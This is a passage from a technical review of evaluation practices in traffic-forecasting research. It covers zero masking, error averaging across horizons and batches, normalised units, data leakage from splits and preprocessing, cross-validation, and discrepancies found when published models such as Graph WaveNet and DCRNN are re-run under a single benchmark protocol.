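A zero may come from a broken sensor, an empty road or stopped traffic, and you can't always tell which from the speed file. Single-loop speed equals flow × average vehicle length ÷ occupancy. On an empty road, both flow and occupancy are zero, so the speed is undefined and a database may store a zero. If a vehicle sits on the loop for a full five-minute interval, flow is zero and occupancy is 100%, so the calculated speed is zero.

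Masking is clearly right when a sensor is broken, because the actual traffic is unknown. But it hides how often a forecasting system would have to work without that sensor.

Masking zero speeds on an empty road loses nothing, because without vehicles there is no speed to forecast. A flow of zero, however, is a correct count. Masking it leaves the error out of the metric when a model forecasts 15 vehicles on an empty ramp.

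Masking does the most harm when traffic has stopped, because it removes the worst jams from the test. Such cases are probably rare on freeways, since queues usually creep forward and a five-minute average of 4 mph stays in the test. But a masked error is unreliable for an engineer who wants warnings of complete blockages.

Researchers usually treat all zeros alike. *GAS-PFN* masks them because zero commonly marks missing data in these files. Liang and colleagues give a different reason: zeros often indicate road closures or system errors, which would distort a measure of performance under normal conditions. Masking is reasonable for readers who care only about those conditions, but closures are real events, and a model that forecasts ordinary traffic on a closed road is not penalized. Occupancy data would help to distinguish a stationary queue, which has high occupancy, from an empty road,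 which has none.

### Zero rates in different datasets

*A comprehensive review of traffic flow prediction* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of zeros in 15 datasets. It gives 7.58% for METR-LA, close to the 8.11% above, but 4.91% for PEMS-BAY, where Zuo and colleagues found 0.0031% (521 of 16.9 million readings). *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) agrees with Zuo and colleagues on both datasets. *TIMBA* (2024) gives 8.10% for METR-LA and 0.02% for PEMS-BAY.

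The review probably counted zeros in the calendar data too. Researchers often store the time of day and the day of the week as two extra numbers with each reading. Midnight is coded as zero, and so is one of the seven days. In METR-LA, that makes 0.35% of the time-of-day values and 14.29% of the weekday values zero. The average of 8.11%, 0.35% and 14.29% is 7.58%, and the same calculation for PEMS-BAY gives 4.91%. Both results match the listed figures exactly.

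If the review treated the four flow datasets in the same way, subtracting the calendar zeros gives their true rates:

| Dataset | Quantity | Listed zero rate | Rate without calendar zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Speed | 7.58% | 8.11% |
| PEMS-BAY | Speed | 4.91% | 0.003% |
| PEMS03 | Flow | 5.10% | 0.67% |
| PEMS04 | Flow | 5.73% | 1.59% |
| PEMS07 | Flow | 5.03% | 0.45% |
| PEMS08 | Flow | 5.07% | 0.35% |
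| SZ-taxi (Shenzhen) | Speed | 26.57% | Unknown |
| NYC-taxi (New York) | Arrivals and departures | 48.63% | Unknown |
| NYC-bike (New York) | Arrivals and departures | 52.55% | Unknown |

The correction changes the masking example only a little, since a zero rate of 7.58% would put the unmasked MAE at 6.9 mph instead of 7.2. It matters much more for PEMS-BAY, where masking has almost no effect. Zuo and colleagues note that the data provider had already filled most of the gaps in PEMS-BAY by interpolation. A low zero rate therefore does not mean that the sensors seldom failed, and masking cannot remove the interpolated values because they look like ordinary speeds.

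The shares of zeros in the taxi and bike data may also have been calculated with calendar values included, at most about 15% of which are zero. If so, the true shares are even higher. The New York datasets divide the city into a grid and count trips into and out of each cell every half hour, so a zero usually means that nobody started or ended a trip there. Masking these zeros would discard about half of the valid data. It could also make a model look worse, whereas on METR-LA it lowers the error. If a model is off by an average of 2 bike trips in empty cells and 4 in the others, its MAE is 4.0 with masking and 2.9 without.

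### One horizon, an average or a pooled error

Papers on traffic speed and papers on traffic flow follow different conventions for reporting error. *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* (2023) uses both, reporting errors at 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead for speeds and a single average over all 12 steps for flows. *GAS-PFN* pools the errors of every step up to the stated horizon.

Suppose a model's MAE is 2.15 mph at five minutes and grows by 0.15 mph with each further step. Its results would look like this:

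| Method | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at that step only | 2.45 | 2.90 | 3.80 |
| Error pooled over all steps up to it | 2.30 | 2.53 | 2.98 |

The pooled error at 60 minutes is 22% lower than the error at the 60-minute step alone, although both are calculated from the same forecasts. A reader who compared the pooled error with another paper's error at the 60-minute step would see an improvement where there was none.

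Whether a paper reports the error at a single horizon or the average over all of them can also change which model comes out ahead. On PEMS04, the error of Ghaffari and colleagues' own model was 0.07 vehicles lower than TESTAM's at 15 minutes, but 0.17 higher at 30 minutes and 0.58 higher at an hour. Averaged over all 12 steps, it was 0.16 higher.

For MAE, averaging the 12 separate errors gives the same result as pooling all the forecasts if each step has the same number of valid readings. This is not true of RMSE. If the RMSE is 4 at half of the steps and 8 at the other half, the average is 6, but pooling gives √((16 + 64) ÷ 2), or about 6.3.

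### Averaging over batches

A test set is often too large for a graphics processor to handle at once, so the program divides it into batches. It can then add up the absolute errors from all the batches and divide by the total number of valid readings, or it can compute an MAE for each batch and average those. The two results usually differ if the batches have different numbers of valid readings and different MAEs.

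If one batch has 100 valid readings and an MAE of 2, and another has 10 valid readings and an MAE of 8, averaging the two batch MAEs gives 5. Pooling the readings gives (100 × 2 + 10 × 8) ÷ 110, or about 2.5. The batch average is about twice as high because it gives each reading in the small batch ten times the weight of one in the large batch. Masking creates such differences whenever an outage removes many readings from the same batch.

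Both methods are in use, sometimes in the same paper. For traffic, Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, compute a masked MAE for each of the 12 horizons and average the results. For air quality, they follow the scoring code released with D²STGNN, a traffic model from 2022. They divide 1,456 forecast times into 364 batches of four, compute a masked MAE for each batch and give every batch equal weight. They describe the procedure, so a reader can reproduce it.

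Averaging by batch also gives too much weight to windows in the last batch, which is usually smaller than the others. Wu and colleagues tested on 5,633 windows from PEMS07. Batches of 64 would split these into 88 full batches and one batch with a single window, and averaging by batch would give that window about 63 times its proper weight. If the MAE is 20 vehicles in every full batch and 40 in the last window, the average by batch is 20.22, while pooling gives 20.00. The difference is about twice the 0.10 vehicles that separated Ghaffari and colleagues' model from STAEformer on PEMS07.

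Some programs drop the last batch if it is incomplete, which makes the test set depend on the batch size. Wu and colleagues' PEMS04 test set has 3,387 windows. Such a program would drop 59 of them (1.7%) with batches of 64, but 315 (9.3%) with batches of 512, which would remove the last 26 hours of the test. Researchers often choose the batch size according to the memory a model needs, so two models in the same table could be tested on different windows. Pooling the errors over all the windows avoids this problem.

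### Normalised or original units

Neural networks train more easily on numbers of similar size, so researchers normalise the data first, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With a mean of 55 mph and a standard deviation of 20 mph, a speed of 65 mph becomes 0.5, and an MAE of 3 mph becomes 0.15. A reader who misses the change of unit may think the smaller figure means a more accurate forecast.

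Shao and colleagues showed this with electricity transformer data, for which researchers commonly report normalised errors. The PatchTST model had a normalised MAE of 0.426, which looks small, but its MAE in the original units was 1.60 and its WAPE was 34.5%.

Changing the units also changed the ranking. Crossformer had the second-lowest normalised MAE of the four models, 0.456, but the highest MAE in the original units, 1.83. The dataset contains seven variables, and normalisation probably gave those with small fluctuations more influence on the average.

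Computing MAE in normalised units can also change which model ranks first if the code scales each road sensor separately. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 vehicles at a busy sensor and 10 at a quiet one. Model A has errors of 20 and 4 vehicles at the two sensors, and model B has errors of 24 and 2. A has the lower MAE in vehicles (12 against 13), but B has the lower MAE in normalised units (0.22 against 0.30). Using a single standard deviation for the whole network would leave the ranking unchanged.

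Normalisation can also make masking fail. If speeds have a mean of 55 mph and a standard deviation of 20 mph, normalisation turns a missing reading stored as 0 into −2.75 and a valid reading of 55 mph into 0. A program that then masks zeros would keep the missing readings and discard some valid ones. Zuo and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing all speeds by the highest speed in the training set, which leaves zeros unchanged. Another solution is to convert the forecasts back to miles per hour or vehicles before masking and scoring them. *Weaver* (2025) reports masked errors on the original scale, as do Wu and colleagues for traffic.

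### The case of StemGNN

Several of these differences can occur together. StemGNN, a graph neural network from 2020, appears in many comparisons of traffic models. When Ghaffari and colleagues included it in theirs, they found that its published errors came from a very different test:

| Choice | Published StemGNN results | Ghaffari and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Step 3 only | Average over steps 1 to 12 |
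| Quantity in PEMS04 | Speed | Flow |
| Sensors in PEMS07 | 228 | 883 |
| Zeros | Counted | Masked |

The published version also trained the model to minimise squared error in normalised units.

PEMS04 allows the confusion between speed and flow because its file has a separate channel, or layer of data, for each.

The 228 sensors probably belong to a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues list PeMSD7(M), which has 228 sensors and contains speeds from May and June 2012, while PEMS07 contains flows from 2017. The similar names make it easy to copy a result into the wrong column.

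Ghaffari and colleagues concluded that StemGNN's published figures were not directly comparable with the others in their table, and ran the model again under their own protocol. In that run, its MAE on PEMS04 was 22.96 vehicles, the highest of the nine models. The original figures may be correct for the test that produced them, but it is a mistake to compare them with errors from another test just because the columns have the same headings.

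### Dates that do not fit the data

Many papers give the wrong end date for PEMS-BAY, 31 May 2017. *GinAR* (2024) gives this date along with the dataset's length of 52,116 five-minute steps, which is almost 181 days. The period from 1 January to 31 May has only 151 days, or 43,488 steps. The period from 1 January to 30 June has 181 days, or 52,128 steps, which is 12 steps (one hour) more than the file contains. The missing hour is probably the one that Californian clocks skip in March.

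*PAST* (2025) and *Weaver* repeat the contradiction in Li and colleagues' description of the data. Researchers probably copied the error from earlier papers, and it does no harm if they all use the same file. It would matter to someone who downloaded new data for the stated dates, or who matched the traffic with weather records and stopped at the end of May. The final 20% of the full file runs from late May to the end of June, whereas the final 20% of a file ending on 31 May would cover only May.

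Liang and colleagues give an even earlier end date for PEMS-BAY, 31 March. If they used only three months, their test data came from the second half of March. But they list the same errors for DCRNN (an MAE of 1.38, 1.74 and 2.07 at the three horizons) as Zuo and colleagues, whose table is based on all 52,116 steps. Either the date is a mistake, or Liang and colleagues' table compares forecasts for March with forecasts for June. The number of time steps and the first and last timestamps of the test set would show which.

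## How test data are held out and how they leak

A test set stands in for future data. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model or its designers before the test, and it usually makes the measured error too low. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on telephone customers, cites a catalogue by Kapoor and Narayanan of 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage. According to *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, their survey showed that leakage can reverse conclusions about which model performs best.

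### Five ways to divide the data

METR-LA covers 119 days. Researchers could divide it in at least five ways, and each answers a different question.

| Design | Training data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 70% of windows, from all 119 days | 20% of windows, from the same days | How well can the model fill gaps in its own training period? |
| Chronological split | 1 March to 23 May | 4 to 27 June | How well does a model trained once forecast later weeks? |
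| Blocked cross-validation | Four of five blocks of about 24 days | The remaining block, each in turn | How well does the model forecast a typical stretch of these four months? |
| Rolling-origin test | March; then March and April; then March to May | April; then May; then June | How well does the method work with regular retraining? |
| Held-out roads | 166 of the 207 sensors | The other 41 sensors | How well does the model work on a road with no history? |

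For a random split, a program builds all the 24-step windows, shuffles them and assigns each to the training, validation or test set. A chronological split cuts the file at two dates. The 70/10/20 split of METR-LA is cut at 23 May and 4 June, and the 60/20/20 split of PEMS04 at 5 and 17 February.

Some programs build the windows first and then split them by date. The last validation window then shares readings with the first 23 test windows. This overlap affects only 0.3% of METR-LA's test windows, and a two-hour gap between the sets removes it.

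Cross-validation means repeating a test with a different part of the data held out each time. The standard version, k-fold cross-validation, shuffles the data before dividing them into k parts. The blocked version keeps consecutive days together. In four of the five rounds in the table, the training data still include days after the test block, and a real forecaster would not have data from those days.

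In each round of a rolling-origin test, the model trains only on data from before the test period. The training period can grow with each round or keep the same length by dropping the oldest data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* distinguishes retraining a model as new data arrive from only giving it the new readings as input. The usual traffic test only gives the model new readings, so its parameters stay fixed after training. *Models for forecasting the traffic flow within the city of Ljubljana* used four pairs of training and test periods, skipping 2014, which had no data.

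Holding out roads is difficult because a sensor a few hundred metres from a training sensor records almost the same traffic. Researchers in other fields where nearby measurements are similar often hold out whole areas of a map. *Road and travel time cross validation for urban modelling* argues that this doesn't suit cities, because physical barriers and road layout shape how people travel. For example, two places on opposite banks of a river can be close on the map but far apart by car. The study therefore groups places by road distance and travel time.

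To find out whether a model works in another city, researchers have to train it in one city and test it in another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) notes that held-out trips measure a route-choice model's accuracy only for the same population and network. A chronological split of METR-LA has the same limit, because it tests the model on later weeks from the same 207 sensors.

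### Random splits and overlapping windows

Neighbouring windows start five minutes apart and share 23 of their 24 steps. If a random split puts 70% of windows in the training set, the chance that neither of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in that set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. About 91% of test windows therefore have at least one immediate neighbour in training. With 60% in training, the figure is 84%.

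The overlap is even worse for the values that the model has to forecast. Every reading is a forecast target in 12 windows. If one of these windows is in the test set, the chance that none of the other 11 is in the training set is 0.3¹¹, or about two in a million, so almost every target value in the test set is also a target value in the training set.

With a random split, a simple model could find the training window most similar to the current one and copy its outcome. If that window starts five minutes before or after the current one, the copied speeds are from five minutes too early or too late, at every horizon. On a road where the speed changes by an average of 2 mph every five minutes, the model's error would be about 2 mph even an hour ahead. DCRNN's error at that horizon on METR-LA, without this leak, was 3.60 mph. Large neural networks can also memorise training examples, so a random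 split probably favours flexible models over simple ones and can change the ranking.

*RainCheck* (2026) found such a reversal in rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh. Under a random split, the training set contained about 80% of the other weather stations' records for the day to be forecast. A model given only the station and the date scored 0.889 on a measure of how well it separated rainy from dry days, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Every model tested chronologically scored lower, including those that used the previous week's rain, the best of which scored 0.879. The date-only model explained 19% of the variation in rainfall under the random split, 8% under the chronological one and none at stations missing from its training data. Randomly splitting individual traffic sensors' records would leak test data in the same way, because a jam at one sensor indicates a jam at the next.

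The size of the effect depends on the data and the amount of overlap. Windows of length L that start s steps apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their readings, which is 95.8% for the usual traffic windows. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) studied models that classify sensor recordings. Increasing the step between windows from 2 to 20 lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.042, and increasing it to 100 lowered precision by 0.256, partly because there were fewer windows to train on. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), building windows before the split lowered a neural network's RMSE from 1.731 to 1.648 in a ten-fold cross-validation. This 4.8% reduction is more than twice the percentage by which Graph WaveNet improved on DCRNN in forecasts an hour ahead.

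*ST-GAT* removes the overlap by starting each window where the previous one ends. For METR-LA this would leave 1,428 of the 34,249 windows, and a random split could still put a test window between two training windows from the same morning. A chronological split solves both problems and keeps all the windows. It is also a useful way to check published work for leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, lists a collapse in performance under a chronological split as a sign of temporal leakage.

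### Leaks before the split

Even a chronological split leaks information about the test period if researchers process the whole series first. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns against normalising, smoothing or decomposing a series before dividing it. These steps differ greatly in how much they reveal about the test period.

Normalising with the mean of the whole file usually does little harm. If speeds in the last fifth of the file average 5 mph lower than in the rest, including them lowers the mean by 1 mph. That shift gives the model almost no information about any particular hour. Computing the mean from the training set alone avoids even this small leak.

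Averages by time of day and day of the week leak more test data, because each is based on only a few readings. PEMS04 contains eight Thursdays, and only the last is in the test set. If a program forecasts the 8:00 flow on the last Thursday by averaging all eight, the true value has a weight of one eighth in its own forecast. The error is then exactly one eighth smaller than with an average of the other seven. This leak can make a historical average look too good as a baseline, and it also benefits any model that takes such averages as input.

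Filling gaps by interpolation can leak a later slowdown into a model's input. Suppose a sensor reports 60 mph at 7:40, fails, and reports 30 mph when it recovers at 8:10. A straight line between the two gives 55, 50, 45 and 40 mph for the steps from 7:45 to 8:00. A model forecasting at 8:00 then has a steady slowdown in its input and only has to extend it. In real use, the latest available reading would be the 60 mph from 7:40. The test also treats the interpolated 35 mph at 8:05 as a measured speed. Both problems may affect PEMS-BAY, whose gaps were filled by interpolation.

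Smoothing can reveal the next reading exactly. A centred moving average over three steps replaces the 8:00 reading with the mean of those at 7:55, 8:00 and 8:05. If the original speeds at 7:55 and 8:00 were 60 and 58 mph and the smoothed value at 8:00 is 52, then the speed at 8:05 must be

3 × 52 − 60 − 58 = 38 mph

Smoothing a traffic series leaks future data if the smoothed values are averages that include later readings. A model that receives both the original and the smoothed series can learn to calculate those later readings, and so forecast a sudden slowdown perfectly. Averaging only current and past readings avoids the leak. If researchers also smooth the test values, they remove some of the abrupt changes that the model should be tested on.

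Decomposition separates a series into slow and fast components, which a model then forecasts separately. Common methods are empirical mode decomposition, variational mode decomposition and wavelets. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), on electricity load, explains that these calculations combine each reading with later ones, so decomposing the whole series leaks future data. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 publications that decompose all their data before dividing them. It also reports Wang and Wu's finding that every new reading significantly changes the earlier components. A model tested on data that were decomposed before being divided therefore gets inputs that could not have been computed at the time of the forecast.

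Traffic researchers use these methods too. In *An Experimental Study on Decomposition-Based Deep Ensemble Learning for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2024), the program joins each input to the readings that follow it, decomposes the combined sequence, and then separates the input from the later readings. If the test windows go through the same steps, the input components contain information about the flows to be forecast. No traffic study appears to have measured how much such a leak lowers the error, so it is unclear how much of the published advantage of decomposition is real.

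Decomposing only the readings available at the time of the forecast prevents this leak. *VMDNet* (2025), a model of electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately. Walk-forward decomposition instead decomposes a longer stretch of past readings and gives the model only the most recent values of each component. Both methods need a new decomposition for every forecast, which takes more computing time than decomposing the whole file once.

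Choosing input sensors can leak test data in a similar way. *Feature selection and extraction in spatiotemporal traffic forecasting* (Pavlyuk, 2019) reviewed 211 publications. In 57% of them, researchers chose the inputs using outside knowledge, such as which road feeds which. Others selected sensors from the traffic data before building a model, for example by picking those whose readings were correlated. This causes a leak if the selection uses the whole dataset rather than only the training period, because the choice of inputs then reflects the test weeks.

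### Choosing models on the test set

If researchers use test errors instead of validation errors to choose which version of a model to keep, the published result benefits from luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions whose test errors vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03 mph. The lowest of the 20 errors will on average be about 0.056 mph below their mean, which is only a little less than Graph WaveNet's lead over DCRNN in forecasts an hour ahead.

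Test results can influence a model's design even when they aren't used to set its parameters. Bellisardi, Mizzi and colleagues (2026) document an example unusually well in *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources*. They built a simulator of daily traffic in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. It estimates how much traffic each road carries rather than forecasting the next hour, but its designers faced the same problem. They used data from 100 road detectors to set the simulator's parameters and kept data from another 97 for testing.

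The team describe the test data as "held out from parameter calibration but not blind". They had used the 97 detectors to decide whether the simulator should include a correction factor for each province. They had also compared earlier versions of the simulator on these detectors before they removed trips with an unidentified origin or destination and added travel time to the route-choice formula. A second test, with 141 detectors in the summer of 2021, had influenced the same decisions, and 60 of its detectors had also been used for calibration.

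The province factors reduced the typical error by about a fifth on both sets of test detectors. Bellisardi and colleagues say that this supports their decision but does not test it independently, because they used the same data to make it. They also reported results for the 81 detectors from 2021 that they had not used to set any parameters. Simulated traffic at these detectors was 11% above the observed total, compared with 10% for all 141, so including the calibration detectors made little difference. Results for the 81 cannot show how much the design decisions mattered, because data from these detectors had influenced those decisions too.

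Few tests in traffic forecasting papers would count as blind by this standard. Since 2017, researchers have published results on the same days of June 2012, so anyone designing a new model can read which earlier ideas worked on them. Even a team that tests its own model only once builds on design choices that others made partly from results on those days. The training data of pretrained forecasters may also include the test files.

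### How short the standard tests are

The standard test periods last between 12 and 36 days. The dates below follow from the length of each file and its customary split.

| Dataset | Test period | Length (days) | Working-day morning peaks | Public holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4–27 June 2012 | 23.8 | 18 | None |
| PEMS-BAY | 25 May – 30 June 2017 | 36.2 | 25 | Memorial Day |
| PEMS03 | 12–30 November 2018 | 18.2 | 13 | Thanksgiving |
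| PEMS04 | 17–28 February 2018 | 11.8 | 7 | Presidents' Day |
| PEMS07 | 18 July – 6 August 2017 | 19.6 | 13 | None |
| PEMS08 | 19–31 August 2016 | 12.4 | 8 | None |

PEMS04's test set covers only seven ordinary morning peaks, so a serious crash on one of those mornings would affect a seventh of them. One of the set's two Mondays is a holiday. METR-LA instead has a holiday weekend, Memorial Day, in its validation period, so researchers choose settings partly on holiday traffic and then test on weeks without a holiday.

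A single test period can also favour a model that happens to suit that part of the year. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* raises this objection to all tests with one fixed starting date. None of the six test periods covers more than one season, so they cannot show whether a model trained in spring would still work in winter.

Test data from a later period may not differ much from the training data. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) plots several standard forecasting datasets around the date that separates training from testing, including one of hourly occupancy on 862 road sensors over 731 days. The regular cycles in these datasets continue across that date, which helps simple models that repeat them. So a chronological split, though it prevents a model from training on future data, doesn't necessarily test how the model copes with change.

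### Cross-validation as an alternative

Cross-validation would test a model on all 119 days of METR-LA instead of only the last 24. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether it is legitimate for data recorded over time.

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six procedures for choosing a model, using four forecasting methods on artificial and real series. They found no practical harm from the theoretical flaws of cross-validation, and cross-validation led to more robust choices than a single test at the end of the series. They recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard procedure.

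Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, also defended the shuffled version on theoretical grounds. It is valid for a model that uses only a series' own past values, if the model's errors are uncorrelated. For example, when a model forecasts the next reading from the previous five, each reading is the value to be predicted in only one example. If the model already captures everything predictable, the rest of that value is chance and cannot be learned from the other examples.

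Hour-ahead traffic models do not meet the conditions under which shuffled cross-validation can be defended. With five-minute readings, each reading is a forecast target in 12 overlapping windows, so shuffling the windows puts test targets in the training set. Even a perfect model would have correlated errors, because an unforeseeable crash at 8:30 causes errors in every hour-long forecast made from 7:30 to 8:25. Graph neural networks also break the conditions by using readings from other roads. Blocked cross-validation leaks much less, because only windows near the edges of a block overlap with the training data.

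Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, used 62 real series to test 11 procedures for estimating a model's error. They set aside the last 30% of each series, applied each procedure to the first 70%, and compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the part set aside. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while procedures that kept the data in order tended to overestimate it.

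The best procedure depended on whether a series was stationary, meaning that its average, its variability and the relation between successive values stay the same over time. Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst on the other 31, where chronological tests were the most accurate. Across all 62 series, the best procedure was a chronological test repeated from ten random dates, each time training on the 60% of the series just before the date and testing on the next 10%. For METR-LA, that would mean training on about 71 days and testing on the next 12.

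Cerqueira and colleagues argue that earlier studies gave cross-validation an advantage by comparing its average over several tests with the result of a single chronological test. Those studies also relied mainly on stationary series, most of them artificial. Traffic is not stationary, since its average at eight in the morning differs from its average at three. Removing the daily and weekly cycles would help, but the effects of incidents, roadworks and seasonal changes would remain. In their own experiments, Cerqueira and colleagues forecast single series one step ahead, so their results are only indirect evidence about road networks. They also cite a study of data from many places by Oliveira and others, who found both cross-validation and chronological tests usable and recommended keeping blocks of data together.

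*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends rolling-origin tests for long series and cross-validation for short ones, provided a check shows that the model's errors are uncorrelated. METR-LA could count as either, since it has 34,272 time steps but covers only 17 weeks. For a model that a road authority would use, a rolling-origin test over several months is probably the best choice, because it keeps the data in time order and covers more than one short period. Blocked cross-validation is a reasonable supplement for checking whether the ranking of models depends on a particular fortnight. Both methods require several training runs, which partly explains why researchers seldom use them for large neural networks.

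### How often transport researchers test on new data

Nearly all papers on neural traffic forecasting report errors on held-out data, even when the split is flawed. Such tests are uncommon in the related field of travel choice models, which explain why people choose a car, a bus or a particular route. *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation* (Parady, Ory and Walker, 2020) reviewed studies published between 2014 and 2018 and found that 92% reported how well the model fitted the data and 64.6% drew policy-relevant inferences, but only 18.1% reported how well the model performed in validation.

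How well a model fits the data used to build it does not reliably show how well it will predict new data. *Validation of a multi modal transit route choice model* compared several versions of a model of how passengers choose public transport routes. A version that accounted for overlap between routes fitted the original period better but did not clearly improve predictions for a later period.

There is no similar figure for how often traffic forecasters use each kind of split. Pavlyuk recorded the forecasting method, the type of road network, the number of sensors and the country for each of the 211 publications, but not how the researchers held out their test data.

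## Re-running published models under one protocol

When one team trains every model on the same data with the same code, differences in masking, test dates and error formulas cannot explain why one model beats another. Such re-runs show that some apparent progress in traffic forecasting came from comparing new models with poor figures for old ones. They also show that two careful teams can get very different errors from the same model.

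### Published and re-run errors

Shao and colleagues built BasicTS, a pipeline that supports more than 30 forecasting models. It normalises all data in the same way, adds the time of day and the day of the week to the readings, trains models by default to minimise masked MAE, and computes every error with the same code. The team started from each model's public code and settings. Where the model's original paper reported a result for a dataset, they tried to tune the model until it did at least as well.

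The table sets their results for Graph WaveNet and DCRNN beside the errors that they collected from other papers.

| Model and dataset | Published MAEs | BasicTS re-run | Reduction from highest published | Reduction from lowest published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS04 | 19.36, 24.89, 25.45, 28.15 | 18.80 | 33% | 3% |
| DCRNN, PEMS04 | 21.22, 23.65, 24.63, 24.70 | 19.66 | 20% | 7% |
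| Graph WaveNet, PEMS08 | 15.07, 18.28, 19.13, 20.30 | 14.67 | 28% | 3% |
| DCRNN, PEMS08 | 16.82, 17.46, 17.86, 18.22 | 15.23 | 16% | 9% |

Shao and colleagues highlight a 33% gap for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04, measured from the worst published value, 28.15, to their own result, 18.80. Their result is 26% better than the most common published value, 25.45, but only 3% better than the best, 19.36, so at least one other team had already got nearly the same performance out of the model.

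The BasicTS comparison covers 12 models on the six older Californian datasets. These are the MAEs, averaged over all 12 steps, with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRNN (2017) | 3.03 | 1.59 | 15.54 | 19.66 | 21.16 | 15.23 |
| STGCN (2018) | 3.11 | 1.63 | 15.83 | 19.76 | 22.25 | 16.19 |
| Graph WaveNet (2019) | 3.03 | 1.59 | **14.59** | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
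| AGCRN (2020) | 3.16 | 1.60 | 15.24 | 19.28 | 20.68 | 15.78 |
| MTGNN (2020) | 3.05 | 1.60 | 14.85 | 19.13 | 21.01 | 15.25 |
| StemGNN (2020) | 3.72 | 1.99 | 16.95 | 22.98 | 22.50 | 16.90 |
| DGCRN (2021) | 2.94 | 1.58 | 14.60 | 18.84 | 20.04 | 14.77 |
| GTS (2021) | 3.13 | 1.68 | 15.41 | 21.32 | 22.47 | 16.92 |
| ST-Norm (2021) | 3.14 | 1.58 | 15.32 | 19.21 | 20.59 | 15.39 |
| D²STGNN (2022) | **2.88** | 1.52 | 14.63 | **18.32** | **19.49** | 14.10 |
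| STEP (2022) | 2.93 | **1.48** | – | **18.32** | – | **14.00** |
| STID (2022) | 3.12 | 1.56 | 15.33 | 18.35 | 19.61 | 14.21 |

Over three years, newer models improved on Graph WaveNet by 3% on PEMS04, about 5% on METR-LA, PEMS07 and PEMS08, and 7% on PEMS-BAY, but none improved on it for PEMS03. AGCRN, MTGNN, StemGNN and GTS are all newer than Graph WaveNet but have higher errors on all six datasets.

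The gains also required much longer training. On METR-LA, one pass through the training data took 28 seconds for Graph WaveNet, 152 for D²STGNN and 497 for STEP. Shao and colleagues conclude that more intricate networks bring very limited improvement, and suggest that researchers work on efficiency and other problems instead.

### Copied baseline figures

Nine of the papers that Shao and colleagues surveyed report an error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04, but they give only four different values. Five papers report 25.45, along with the same RMSE and MAPE and the same three figures for PEMS08. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so most of these papers must have copied the numbers.

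Such a figure can make a new model look better than it is. Rodrigues (2022), in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks in transport prediction*, re-ran the code of STG-NCDE, a graph neural network from 2022, on PEMS04 and lists an MAE of 19.21. That is 23% lower than the 24.89 that STG-NCDE's own paper gives for Graph WaveNet, but 2% higher than the 18.80 that Shao and colleagues got from Graph WaveNet.

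This is also a comparison across papers and has the usual risks. Shao and colleagues tuned Graph WaveNet and trained it in a pipeline with calendar inputs, and STG-NCDE might also have done better there. STG-NCDE does worse than the re-run Graph WaveNet on RMSE (31.09 against 30.14) but better on MAPE (12.76% against 13.19%). Shao and colleagues list STG-NCDE among the newer models that they say Graph WaveNet significantly outperforms, but their published table has no run of it. The results are good evidence that the 23% lead is not real, but weak evidence about which model is better.

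Copying results from several papers can also change the ranking of the older models. STG-NCDE's paper lists DCRNN at 21.22 and Graph WaveNet at 24.89, figures that appear in different earlier papers. DCRNN therefore seems 15% better than Graph WaveNet, but in BasicTS it is about 5% worse.

Comparing the worst figures with the historical average would have cast doubt on them. Rodrigues found that the historical average has an MAE of 26.26 on the PEMS04 test set. A network given the last hour of traffic should do much better than an average that doesn't use it, but the worst figures are 24.89, which is only 5% lower, and 28.15, which is higher.

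Copying baseline results from earlier papers can also pass on weak baselines under misleading labels. Rodrigues found that some baselines called "ARIMA" used the simplest form of the method, which forecasts from only the latest reading. Some "historical averages" averaged the last few readings rather than readings from the same hour in earlier weeks.

The results that designers report for their own models seem more reliable than the results other people get when they run those models. Rodrigues re-ran the code from eight publications and mentions a mismatch with the published results for only one, T-GCN, a graph neural network tested on taxi speeds in Shenzhen. So the problem is probably less that designers make false claims than that rivals put little effort into a model they hope to beat.

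### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

Researchers were building common test beds before BasicTS. In 2021, Wang and colleagues released LibCity, and Jiang and colleagues released DL-Traff. Tests in LibCity, like those in BasicTS, produced errors that differed greatly from the published ones. Shao and colleagues object that many of the earlier benchmarks trained each model in its own pipeline, so differences in data preparation and training remained.

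Li, Feng and colleagues (2021) published a third benchmark together with their own model, DGCRN, in *Dynamic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Prediction*. The benchmark covers METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and a new dataset, NE-BJ, which contains speeds on 500 road segments in north-east Beijing on weekdays in July 2020. DGCRN had the lowest error on most measures.

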